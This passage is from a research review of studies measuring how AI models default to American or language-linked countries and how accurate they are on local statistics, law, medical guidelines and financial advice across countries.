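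Countries with more speakers of the language tended to have higher ratios, but having ten times as many speakers went with a ratio only 0.19 higher. This logarithmic relationship accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between countries, whereas a straight-line relationship accounted for 14 per cent. The analysis did not include a country's wealth or how much text its people put online, either of which could explain part of the pattern.

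A tilt towards large countries is partly justified. If a model has to guess a user's country, guessing Mexico will mislead fewer people than guessing Honduras. But the errors then always affect people in the same small countries.

### What instruction tuning changes

About a dozen of the open models came in two versions, with and without instruction tuning. The team gave both versions three worked examples unrelated to any place, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that both would reply in the same short format. The tuned versions were more biased toward the US in every model family, and larger models were more biased than smaller ones.

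Much of this increase seems to come from tuned models giving more answers per question. The models whose number of answers rose most also had the largest rise in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). A model that gave only the Korean phone code before tuning now gives several, usually including the American one. Tuning also tended to reduce the regional bias, perhaps for the same reason, but the correlation with the number of answers was weak enough to be due to chance.

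A different experiment suggests that lists are only part of the explanation, and that instruction tuning may have done more harm than just making answers longer. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) studied training meant to make a model equally knowledgeable in every language. Such training helps with questions that have one answer everywhere, such as how much of the body is water. It could do harm with emergency numbers, because it teaches the model that the language of a question should not affect the answer.

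Researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B with three methods and tested them in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test covered academic subjects, and the other covered everyday local life, with the country's name removed from each question. The simplest method, instruction tuning on 6,000 English exchanges put through Google Translate, raised academic scores by 0.9 percentage points and did the least damage to local answers. A more forceful method, which rewards answers in the language of the question over English ones, raised academic scores by 1.9 points and lowered local scores by 3.4.

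These tests were multiple-choice, so the models could not list several answers. When the question was in another language, the trained models still became more likely to pick the American or British option as training went on. The effect was small, a few points on one medium-sized model, and commercial developers use far larger and more varied training sets. But it shows that training can change which country's answer a model chooses, as well as how many answers it gives.

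### Law and administration in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh studied the subjects that LocQA barely covers. Their 60 prompts are short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese. They tested four American and three Chinese models without a system prompt, with one that asked for helpful, direct and concise answers, and with one that asked for a single answer only. An annotator recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 replies mainly described, without seeing which model had written it.

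Pooling all seven models gives these percentages:

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Helpful | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| Single answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
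| Single answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

With no system prompt, nearly half of the English replies compared several countries, and only a quarter described the American system alone. Half of the Chinese replies described China alone. When the system prompt called for a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the English replies described the American system and 53.3 per cent of the Chinese replies described China's.

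The language of the prompt mattered much more than where the developer was based. Under the single-answer prompt, Chinese models described the American system in 81 per cent of their English replies, compared with 70 per cent for American models. Under all three conditions, all seven models leaned towards China when prompted in Chinese and towards the United States when prompted in English.

These defaults poorly serve a Kenyan who writes in English. With no system prompt, 27 per cent of the English replies described only the United States or China, and the replies that compared several countries may not have included Kenya. Under the single-answer prompt, three-quarters described only the United States or China. At most 16 per cent could have described Kenya, and that figure includes replies about every other country.

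The two audits seem to disagree about Chinese. LocQA found too many American answers across languages, while Wang and Suresh found almost no American replies to Chinese prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted. LocQA counts an American answer anywhere in a list, but Wang and Suresh put a list under "several countries". LocQA also found that only a small share of replies gave the American answer in place of the local one. The two audits also covered different topics.

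Relying on a single annotator is not a serious problem here. The second annotator disagreed on about one label in six, which could shift these percentages by several points but could hardly produce a 50-point gap between languages.

The Chinese wording is a bigger concern. The prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt also contains the term for "administrative reconsideration", a procedure in mainland Chinese law. So the Chinese prompts contain some clues about location that the English ones lack. Wang and Suresh accept that they cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translated wording.

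### Language as a proxy for place

Guessing the country from the language can be reasonable, depending on the language. If $p_c$ is the share of people writing in a language who live in country $c$, a model that always answers for the most common country will be wrong about the country for a share $1 - \max_c p_c$ of them. That share is close to zero for Japanese but large for Spanish, because even Mexico, the country with the most native speakers, has only about a quarter of them.

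A model's guess about the user's country can also change advice that never mentions a country. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The 38-year-old patient had blurred vision, morning nausea and a headache that had lasted two weeks. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence that placed the patient in the United States.

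| Language | Sent to the emergency room, no location | With the patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. When Wong placed the patient in Tokyo but kept the question in English, the emergency-room rate fell from 30 to 7 per cent, and with the patient in Mumbai it fell to zero. When the model translated the Japanese version into English and answered the translation, the rate was 37 per cent, so a failure to understand the Japanese is an unlikely explanation.

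Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs. The results for Tokyo and Mumbai support the second step, since naming a place clearly changed the advice. But when the patient was in the United States, results for the six versions still ranged from 40 per cent in English to 97 per cent in Chinese. They should have been similar if language mattered only as a clue to place, so something else about the language or the phrasing must have mattered. Nobody independent had checked that the six descriptions were equivalent.

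The experiment also covers only one case and one model, and Wong did not have clinicians judge which advice was right. If the result generalises, though, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco would be less likely than an English-speaking neighbour to be told to go to the emergency room. The Hindi speaker would have no way to notice, because the model's explanations never mentioned a country.

### Knowing a local fact and volunteering it

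A model that gives the wrong country's answer may still be able to give the right one. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o replied "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

One study gave seven models two-option questions about names, cities and customs, where one option was American and the other local. It asked the questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with no other clue to the country, and then in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". For most models, the share of local answers was more than 10 percentage points higher when the sentence was included. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version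 of Gemma 2 to 22 for the 27-billion one.

The largest gap was 68 points, for a small model called Aya in Bengali. The comparison changes both the language and the context, so a gap that size may reflect the model's ability in Bengali as much as its assumptions.

Veselovsky and colleagues also made local answers more common without telling the model where the user was. They recorded a model's internal activity with and without the sentence about the user's country, and averaged the difference. They then added this difference back while the model answered questions without the sentence. For questions about cities, the share of local answers rose from 43 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent, depending on how they calculated the difference, compared with 100 per cent when the question included the sentence. So the model contained much of the local knowledge. Han and colleagues used a similar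 method to recover some, but not all, of what their training had suppressed.

When Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. This is a drawback in open-ended writing, but it matters less for a question about tax deadlines.

Models still give some American answers when the question names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated LocQA with the country stated, for example "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?". American answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models. They take this as a sign that improving models' accuracy will not by itself remove the bias. But the number of American answers could still fall, because more accurate models make fewer errors overall. If a model's error rate fell from 40 to 10 per cent while the American share of those errors doubled from 10 to 20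 per cent, American errors would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of all answers.

Testing one country at a time also has a weakness, since a model can get Mexico right with an answer it would give for any country. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) therefore pairs countries whose answers to the same question differ, and checks whether a model's preference moves the right way for both. The paper's own 3-billion-parameter model passed this test in 21 per cent of pairs, and a version trained on articles labelled with their place of publication passed in 24 per cent. Both models are far smaller than commercial assistants, so the method is more relevant here than the scores.

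### How far bare questions resemble real ones

Few people type only "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They might also mention a town, a price in shillings or the name of a school exam. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as a dish, a city or a currency, in front of a question, the gap between the local knowledge models have and what they use without being asked shrank sharply. Audits of bare questions therefore probably overstate how often models default to the wrong country in longer conversations.

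However, models do not always use the clues. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote English conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a French shop or a phone number in the French format. Each ended with a question about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer showed. After one hint, the models could name the user's country about 80 per cent of the time, and after two they almost always could. They used that country's units much less often. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the stronger models used the right units about as often as they could name the country.

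When given no hints, the models that guessed a country mostly guessed the United States. They gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use, so the default seems to vary from fact to fact. One reply could give a farmer a field size in square metres and a fertiliser price in dollars, and the metric units would make the price look more local than it was.

Two other studies suggest that the tilt extends beyond the official facts in LocQA. *LUCid* (2026) found that when models had no information about the user, most of their answers to location-sensitive questions assumed an American or other Western setting. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4o's default answers to vague questions suited Western and high-income users best. However, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated how well the answers suited each group, and it could have a similar tilt.

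Both main audits are weakest on the places where a wrong default might matter most. LocQA's 49 language-country pairings include only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It includes countries with at least a million native speakers of the language, a rule that works against places where people mostly learn English as a second language. The English list omits Kenya, Nigeria and India, and the Portuguese list has Brazil and Portugal but not Angola or Mozambique. Swahili, Hausa, Bengali and Arabic are missing. The US-bias score also leaves out questions in English, which many Kenyans and Nigerians would use.

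A service can also tell the model where the user is, which none of these questions did. But *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given a location sometimes worked it into answers that had nothing to do with place. An assistant can instead ask where the user is, or decline to answer, as GPT-4o did for 64 per cent of the questions about cities that Veselovsky and colleagues asked without context.

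## Tests that name the country and check the facts

Telling a model that the user is in Nigeria usually stops it from assuming another country, although Mor-Lan and colleagues still found some American answers when their questions stated the country. Models still have gaps in local knowledge, which researchers have measured by checking replies about named countries against official figures, the texts of laws and exam answer keys.

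### National statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, took 11 statistics from the World Bank, such as population, unemployment and maternal deaths, each available for about 200 countries. They put 2,225 questions to each of 20 models released in 2023 and told the models to reply with a number only. If $a$ is the model's number and $b$ the World Bank's, the error is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

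An exact answer scores 0, and an answer that is double or half the true figure scores 0.5.

The average error was 0.32 for countries in North America and 0.46 for those in sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.35 for the richest group of countries to 0.48 for the poorest. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A model that gives 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person for a country that emits 0.1 gets an error of 0.67. If it gives 15.2 tonnes for a country that emits 15, it is also 0.2 tonnes out, but the error is only 0.01. Emissions were one of the statistics with the widest gaps. But errors were usually larger for poorer countries on the other statistics too, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

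Models of that period were much better at giving a rough picture than exact figures. Manvi and colleagues gave them the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as infant mortality and rainfall. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings put places in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for infant mortality and 0.82 for rainfall, where 1 is perfect. The remaining errors were systematic, as models tended to rank population density too low in Africa and India, and infant mortality too low in South and South-East Asia.

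All these models are now old. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) is more recent but adds little. Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, for the 2025 values of eight statistics about the AI industry in 213 countries and territories. The model gave a number in 11.4 per cent of its replies, and Hung did not check whether the numbers were right. Ten of the 30 places with the most refusals were in sub-Saharan Africa, but a refusal was the correct reply because the 2025 figures did not exist when Meta released the model.

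*NaijaFacts* is much better evidence. Its 100 questions, mostly about population and health, have official answers for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. When asked in English, eight models averaged 20 per cent on Nigeria, 49 per cent on Britain and 50 per cent on the United States. The three strongest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the two rich countries but only 28 or 29 per cent on Nigeria.

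Language can't explain a gap between questions that were all in English. When the questions were in Nigerian languages, letting the models answer in English changed their accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The amount of text about a country doesn't explain much either, since the models did about equally well on Britain and the United States, even though the United States has a far larger presence online.

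*NaijaFacts* suggests that the Nigerian figures are public but appear in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. British and American figures also come from tables, but journalists and websites probably repeat them far more often.

Models may also do worse on the Nigerian questions partly because the facts are recent. The answers to 81 of the 100 questions come from a single report on a 2024 survey. The report came out in 2025, possibly too late for some of the models' training. *NaijaFacts* rejects this explanation because models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census. But only three questions draw on that census, so the gap may still be somewhat smaller for older statistics.

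A second test consisted of 6,689 questions in English, covering all 54 African countries. Claude Opus 5 got 98 per cent right on politics and 96 per cent on culture, but 26 per cent on statistics. Its overall accuracy ranged from 29 per cent for Chad to 58 per cent for Morocco. Its accuracy on the facts that farmers and patients need probably falls between its scores for politics and statistics. Many websites repeat which drug a country recommends first for malaria, but this month's price of subsidised fertiliser may appear only in a ministry notice and a few news reports.

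A country's income only partly explains how accurate models are about it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for richer countries, but income per person accounted for only 11 to 27 per cent of the variation between countries, depending on the model. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on questions with lists as answers, models did worst on Africa and Asia but did well on South America. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that some models were more accurate about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* cites a test in which models recalled American events much better than Brazilian or French ones. The evidence that models do worse is most consistent for Africa.

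### One legal problem in three cities

Legal systems are harder to compare than statistics, because one country may cover in a single statute what another covers in five. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, avoided this problem by starting with people's problems. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They shortened each post to a brief scenario with a question and removed clues to the place, such as the names of courts. They then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn.

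In one scenario, a tenant was still waiting to get a deposit back 45 days after the lease ended. The model had to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law that supported its answer, and summarise that section. The team asked each question ten times and kept the most common reply.

Two lawyers looked up the cited sections and compared them with the summaries. They recorded a minor hallucination if the summary was right in most essential respects or the reference was slightly off, and a major one if the summary was mostly wrong or the section didn't exist. When both lawyers labelled the same replies, their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

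| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

The first figure in each cell is the share of replies with any hallucination, and the figure in brackets is the share with a major one. For all three models combined, the differences between cities are far too large to be due to chance. For individual models, the evidence that cities differ is stronger for major hallucinations than for hallucinations of any kind.

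Gemini looks better here than it should because the rates count a reply that no written law applied as free of hallucination, and Gemini gave that reply in about a quarter of cases. When it did cite a law, its replies contained errors 64 per cent of the time in Los Angeles, 66 per cent in London and 83 per cent in Sydney.

A hallucinated law doesn't always mean bad advice. In the deposit case, the model correctly told the Los Angeles tenant that the landlord had 21 days to return the money, but it cited the wrong subsection. In a Sydney case, the model answered that a court could proceed without a defendant who had fled and issue an arrest warrant, but the section it cited covers how offenders can challenge the loss of parole. The lawyers didn't grade the advice, so the rates mainly show how often a person who quoted the law to a landlord or a judge would have been wrong.

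Curran and colleagues suspect that models are less reliable on the law of smaller jurisdictions because people write less about it. New South Wales, the state around Sydney, has about 8 million people, compared with about 39 million in California. Replies that cited Australia's national employment act had a hallucination rate of 39 per cent. All 32 replies that cited the New South Wales tenancy act, which applies only in that state, were wrong. On employment questions, the hallucination rate was slightly lower for Sydney (41 per cent) than for Los Angeles (43 per cent). So the models' main weakness in Sydney seems to have been state law.

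Californian law may also be easier to cite. The replies for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, mostly a few large codes, while those for London cited 78. The posts probably came largely from Americans, since the team had to remove words such as "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. The problems they describe may fit Californian law better than English law.

The models date from late 2024, so newer ones may make fewer errors. A more lasting limitation is that all three cities in *Place Matters* are rich and English-speaking. If the models had this much trouble with state tenancy law in Australia, they could well have more with the law of a small, poor country.

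### Indian and Japanese law

Several tests of AI models cover Indian law. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on India's public law exams. The best models consistently passed the multiple-choice papers and often matched or beat recent top scorers. Lawyers graded the models' long written answers to an exam for Supreme Court advocates, and no model beat the top human candidate. The graders complained, among other things, that models cited authorities poorly and failed to follow the court's procedures and formats.

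Citation was also the weak point in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), which asked models for at least five relevant decisions by Indian courts and found that they tended to invent cases. *PROSLEX* (2026) tested whether models could identify which sections of the Indian Penal Code applied to a case. DeepSeek, the best general-purpose model without special training, scored 0.64 out of 1. InLegalBERT, a much smaller model trained on Indian legal text, scored 0.82. India replaced the Penal Code with a new criminal code in July 2024, so the test does not measure whether a model knows which law applies to crimes committed since then.

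These results do not show that models know Indian law less well than American law, because nobody asked them matching questions about both. Models invent American cases too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which hallucination rates on questions about US federal court cases ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. The paper also argues that people without lawyers may get more false answers than tests suggest, because they describe their problems in everyday words or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the model may accept.

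A rich country can have the same problem. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in 189 answers. About 15 per cent of references to laws were false, compared with 67 per cent of references to precedents. In both India and Japan, models were less reliable on court decisions than their general legal ability would suggest. This matters most where judges rely heavily on earlier decisions, as they do in India, Kenya and Nigeria, but tests of African law seem to be rare.

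### What exam and culture scores measure

Developers often cite scores on multilingual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as evidence that a model works well around the world. Benchmarks measure quite different things. Global-MMLU contains translated questions from a US-centred exam set, so a high score in Swahili shows that a model can answer American exam questions in Swahili. BLEnD covers everyday culture in 16 countries and 13 languages. CulturalBench covers the cultures of 45 countries, with all questions in English. INCLUDE's questions come from local exams in 44 languages, so it is closer to practical advice.

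*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) extended the last of these to over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, with sources including school exams, professional certificates and driving tests. The team used GPT-5.5 to sort the questions by how much their answers depend on place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in their original language.

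| Model | Same answer everywhere | Answer depends on the country | Well-documented facts about a place | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |

The second column of scores is the most relevant to advice because it includes speed limits, prescription rules and court procedure, though it also includes contested history and politics. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting in only 76 per cent of the cases they checked, so small differences between columns mean little. But the drop from well-documented to mainly local facts is large, averaging 14.5 points for the four commercial models, and it appears in every model.

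These scores also overstate how much the models know, because a model that knows nothing can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. Gemini's 77.7 per cent would then mean that it knew about 70 per cent of the answers. On 13.6 per cent of the questions about facts specific to a place, the models as a group did no better than guessing, in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions.

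When Romanou and colleagues translated the questions into English, Gemini's score on questions whose answer depends on the country fell from 77.7 to 69.7 per cent. Translation may have removed the only clue to the country. For example, a question about speed limits no longer suggests Poland once it is translated from Polish. But Gemini's score on mainly local facts, where the country was usually clear, fell even further, from 75.2 to 63.3 per cent. Poor translations or better recall in the original language must therefore account for some of the drop.

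Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that a model gives sound advice. An exam question contains every fact needed to answer it and lists the right answer among the options. A tenant asking for help may leave out the date on the lease, and the model has to write its own answer. A model that does well in one subject may also do badly in another. Claude Opus 5 scored 96 per cent on African culture but 26 per cent on African statistics. Checking answers against a key also won't detect advice that people can't carry out.

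### When the model can search the web

Tests of memory may exaggerate the harm to users, because few people ask a chatbot for Nigeria's fertility rate, and an assistant with web search can look it up. The best evidence for this comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who tested one model from the company Cohere with and without web search. Search cut the model's average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest groups of countries from 0.15 to 0.02.

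That is encouraging, but World Bank statistics are about the easiest facts to look up. One English-language website has them for nearly every country, so Chad's figures are as easy to find as Switzerland's. A Kenyan fertiliser price or a New South Wales tenancy rule may be much harder to find.

Search results also depend on where the searcher is and which sources the search engine favours. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) fetched documents through a search set to the United States, and suggests that this may have under-represented information from some other countries. *Web search in Latin America* compared search engines with four models that could search, using questions about 1,901 recent events in nine countries. For a local user writing in the local language, an average of 41.3 per cent of the news outlets returned by search engines were domestic, and the models' shares were 3.6 to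 11.6 percentage points lower. The models were older and mostly small. The result is a reason for caution about sources more than a measure of error, because a foreign newspaper can be right about Peru.

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested models' ability to find facts separately from their ability to use them. Its questions covered 201 countries and territories and required some calculation, such as the distance between two towns. In some runs the models had to find the facts themselves, and in others the team supplied them. Live search was only half to three-quarters as effective as supplying the facts. Models answering from memory did worse on low-income places, and supplying the facts widened the gap. It isn't clear why, and calculating distances is very different from advising on medicines. Still, correct facts alone may not be enough to make a model equally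 useful everywhere. Studies of retrieval from local documents address that question more directly.

Search also helps only if the model uses it when its memory is wrong, and a source in the reply doesn't prove that the model searched. In 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank, Moayeri and colleagues found an average error of 0.465, no better than in replies without a source. Asking the same question several times may be a better check. In *Place Matters*, the more often a model repeated exactly the same reply, the less likely that reply was to misstate the law. On national statistics, this check worked well for population, where errors tended to be larger for countries whose answers varied more (a correlation of 0.75), but not at all for output per worker. A service could run a search whenever the model's answers differ, but it would miss wrong answers that the model gives every time.

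## Experiments that pose the same problem for different countries

Much advice can't be marked right or wrong the way *NaijaFacts* marked answers to its questions on statistics. For example, no official figure exists for how much of a household's savings should be in stocks. But researchers can pose the same problem for several countries and see whether a model's advice changes. If the model recommends the same portfolio to Kenyan and Swedish households with the same savings, its advice may not account for something important, such as the size of the state pension.

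The weakness of this design is that researchers first have to argue how the answer should change between countries. Otherwise they can't tell whether an unchanged answer is a mistake, or whether a changed one is any better, since the model may have changed it for a bad reason. The argument is easiest to make when professionals in each country have already written down what they would do.

### Conflicting guidelines on brain scans

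Doctors in different countries sometimes order different scans for the same patient. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, so that clot-dissolving treatment can begin. French protocols favour an early MRI scan, which helps find the cause and predict the outcome. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) used such differences to test which country's guidelines the models follow.

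The researchers wrote 30 vignettes, each about a patient for whom an American guideline conflicts with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. The guidelines might disagree about whether to scan, which scan to use, when to do it or how. The researchers first gave the models only the vignette, in English and then in French. Next they told the models which guideline to follow, the American one in one prompt and the conflicting one in another. Finally, they let the models search the web or gave them the full guideline as a PDF. A neuroradiologist and a trainee judged the answers.

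The first three models in the table come from American, French and Chinese companies, and the team tested them in spring 2025. MedGemma 1.5 is a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, and the team did not test it with search or PDFs. All figures are out of 30 answers.

| Model | Followed US guideline, none named (English) | Followed US guideline, none named (French) | Followed US guideline when named | Followed non-US guideline when named | Non-US guideline named, with web search | Non-US guideline named, with full text |
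|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 27 | 26 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 1 | – | – |

When the prompt named no guideline, all three large models followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. Prompting in French made little difference. Even Mistral's model, which was made in France, gave the American answer in 24 cases when prompted in French. In Wang and Suresh's audit, by contrast, the language of the prompt largely determined which country's system a reply described.

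The medical literature may explain the contrast. French tax offices publish in French about French taxes, but much medical research is written in English and comes from the United States. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which 30.6 per cent of the citations were to American research. No other country's research reached 15 per cent of citations, even in that country's own guidelines.

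When the prompt named a guideline from outside the United States, the three large models followed it in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases, which wrong defaults can't explain. Given the full text as a PDF, they followed it in 24 to 27 cases. They could therefore apply the foreign guideline, and the earlier failures look mostly like a local knowledge gap. Web search closed much of the gap for GPT-o3 but helped DeepSeek much less. The team ran the search and PDF tests on the companies' public websites and the other tests through their programming interfaces, so part of the improvement could come from differences between the two.

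The team chose cases in which the guidelines conflict, so the figure of 27 out of 30 does not estimate how often models give French doctors foreign advice. The American answer is not necessarily bad medicine, since an expert society recommends it, but following it in France can cause practical problems. A hospital that has organised its stroke care around MRI may lose time if a doctor orders a CT scan, and French courts judge malpractice by what a reasonable clinician in France would have done.

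All the guidelines also come from rich countries, so the experiment could not detect advice that can't be followed because there is no scanner. Ratings by African clinicians are better suited to detecting such advice.

### One portfolio problem in 21 countries

Finance has no comparable set of national guidelines for households. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* (Bäckman, 2026), a working paper from the Frankfurt financial research institute SAFE, posed the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly the same for every country, although the models' explanations referred to local conditions. The choice of model did change the advice.

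Those explanations could easily mislead a user. A Brazilian who reads a paragraph about Brazilian conditions will probably assume that those conditions affected the recommendation below it. Only someone who had seen the answers for the other 20 countries would know that the conditions had little effect on it.

This experiment changed country and language together, so it would have been hard to tell which one caused any large differences in the advice. But the advice was nearly uniform, so neither can have mattered much unless their effects happened to cancel out.

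Should the advice have differed? Pensions are one reason to think so. A reliable state pension works like a very safe bond that the household already owns. Let $S$ be the household's savings and $P$ the value of its future pension in today's money. If the household wants a fraction $k$ of its total wealth in stocks, the fraction of its savings to put in stocks is

$$\frac{k\,(S + P)}{S}$$

Suppose $k$ is 30 per cent and the household has savings of 100,000. If it has no pension, it should put 30 per cent of its savings in stocks. If it also has a pension worth 100,000, it should put 60 per cent of its savings in stocks, because half of its wealth is already safe. The pension counts for less if inflation can erode it or the government may not pay it in full.

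Inflation also affects how safe cash is. A savings account that pays 5 per cent gains about 3 per cent in purchasing power over a year if prices rise by 2 per cent, but loses 12.5 per cent if they rise by 20 per cent. The safety of savings also depends on deposit insurance, which repays savers up to a limit if their bank fails. Where it is missing or the limit is low, a household with a lot of cash has good reason to spread it over several banks.

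Finally, the household needs a fund it can buy at a reasonable price. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that clients of Canadian financial advisers paid average fees of more than 2.7 per cent a year, which cancelled out the extra return they earned by taking more risk. Advice to put more in stocks that is sound in a country with cheap funds may therefore waste a household's money in a country where fees are high.

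These considerations can call for opposite changes to the standard portfolio. A weak state pension is a reason to hold fewer stocks, and high inflation may be a reason to hold less cash. In any one country they could cancel out, leaving the standard portfolio about right by luck, but it is much less plausible that they cancel out in all 21. The uniform advice is therefore good evidence that some of it is wrong, but it doesn't show where or by how much.

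Missing local facts are probably only part of the explanation. Bäckman also found that the models failed to take account of what the household owns and owes, even when the prompt stated it. A model that makes little use of a debt described in the prompt may make just as little use of a correct description of the Kenyan pension system.

Human advisers do something similar. The Canadian advisers directed clients into much the same portfolios whatever the clients' attitude to risk or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio predicted the client's well, so the advice, as with the models, depended heavily on whom the client asked. A model's tendencies affect more people than one adviser's do, because they affect users in every country where the model is used.

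### A thousand clients and one question

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked more closely at which circumstances affect a model's advice, though they did not compare countries. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, number of dependants and other characteristics varied almost independently, and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money between 20 investment products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the profiles, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

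The client's stated risk tolerance had 88 per cent of the weight in predicting how much GPT-4o put in stocks, and 55 per cent for the full version of GPT-5.4. Income had little weight for most models. The newer models used more of the client's profile, but their portfolios varied less from client to client than GPT-4o's did.

It isn't clear that models are wrong to respond strongly to risk tolerance. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable, partly because it followed the investor's attitude to risk. Ross and Lo reply that this attitude covers only a client's willingness to take risks, while American suitability rules also require advisers to consider the client's capacity to bear losses.

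Most differences between countries affect people's capacity to bear losses. A Nigerian and a Dane may be equally willing to take investment risks, but if only the Dane has a generous state pension, the same loss could hurt the Nigerian far more. A model that relies on their stated attitude to risk will therefore tend to give them the same portfolio.

The profiles named no country, but the list of products implied the United States. It included American municipal bonds, funds that track the S&P 500, a health savings account and a 529 plan, an American tax-favoured account for education costs. Clients with an education goal tended to get more in tax-favoured accounts, which is sensible in the United States, but families in most other countries could not use the tax break.

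Web search could bring in local conditions, but the model never used it when it was merely available, and searched for only 0.7 per cent of clients when the instructions encouraged it. When the instructions required a search, the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios became more similar across clients. For the full version, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results drew the models towards the same currently popular products. If the same happened across borders, search could make advice more up to date without making it more local.

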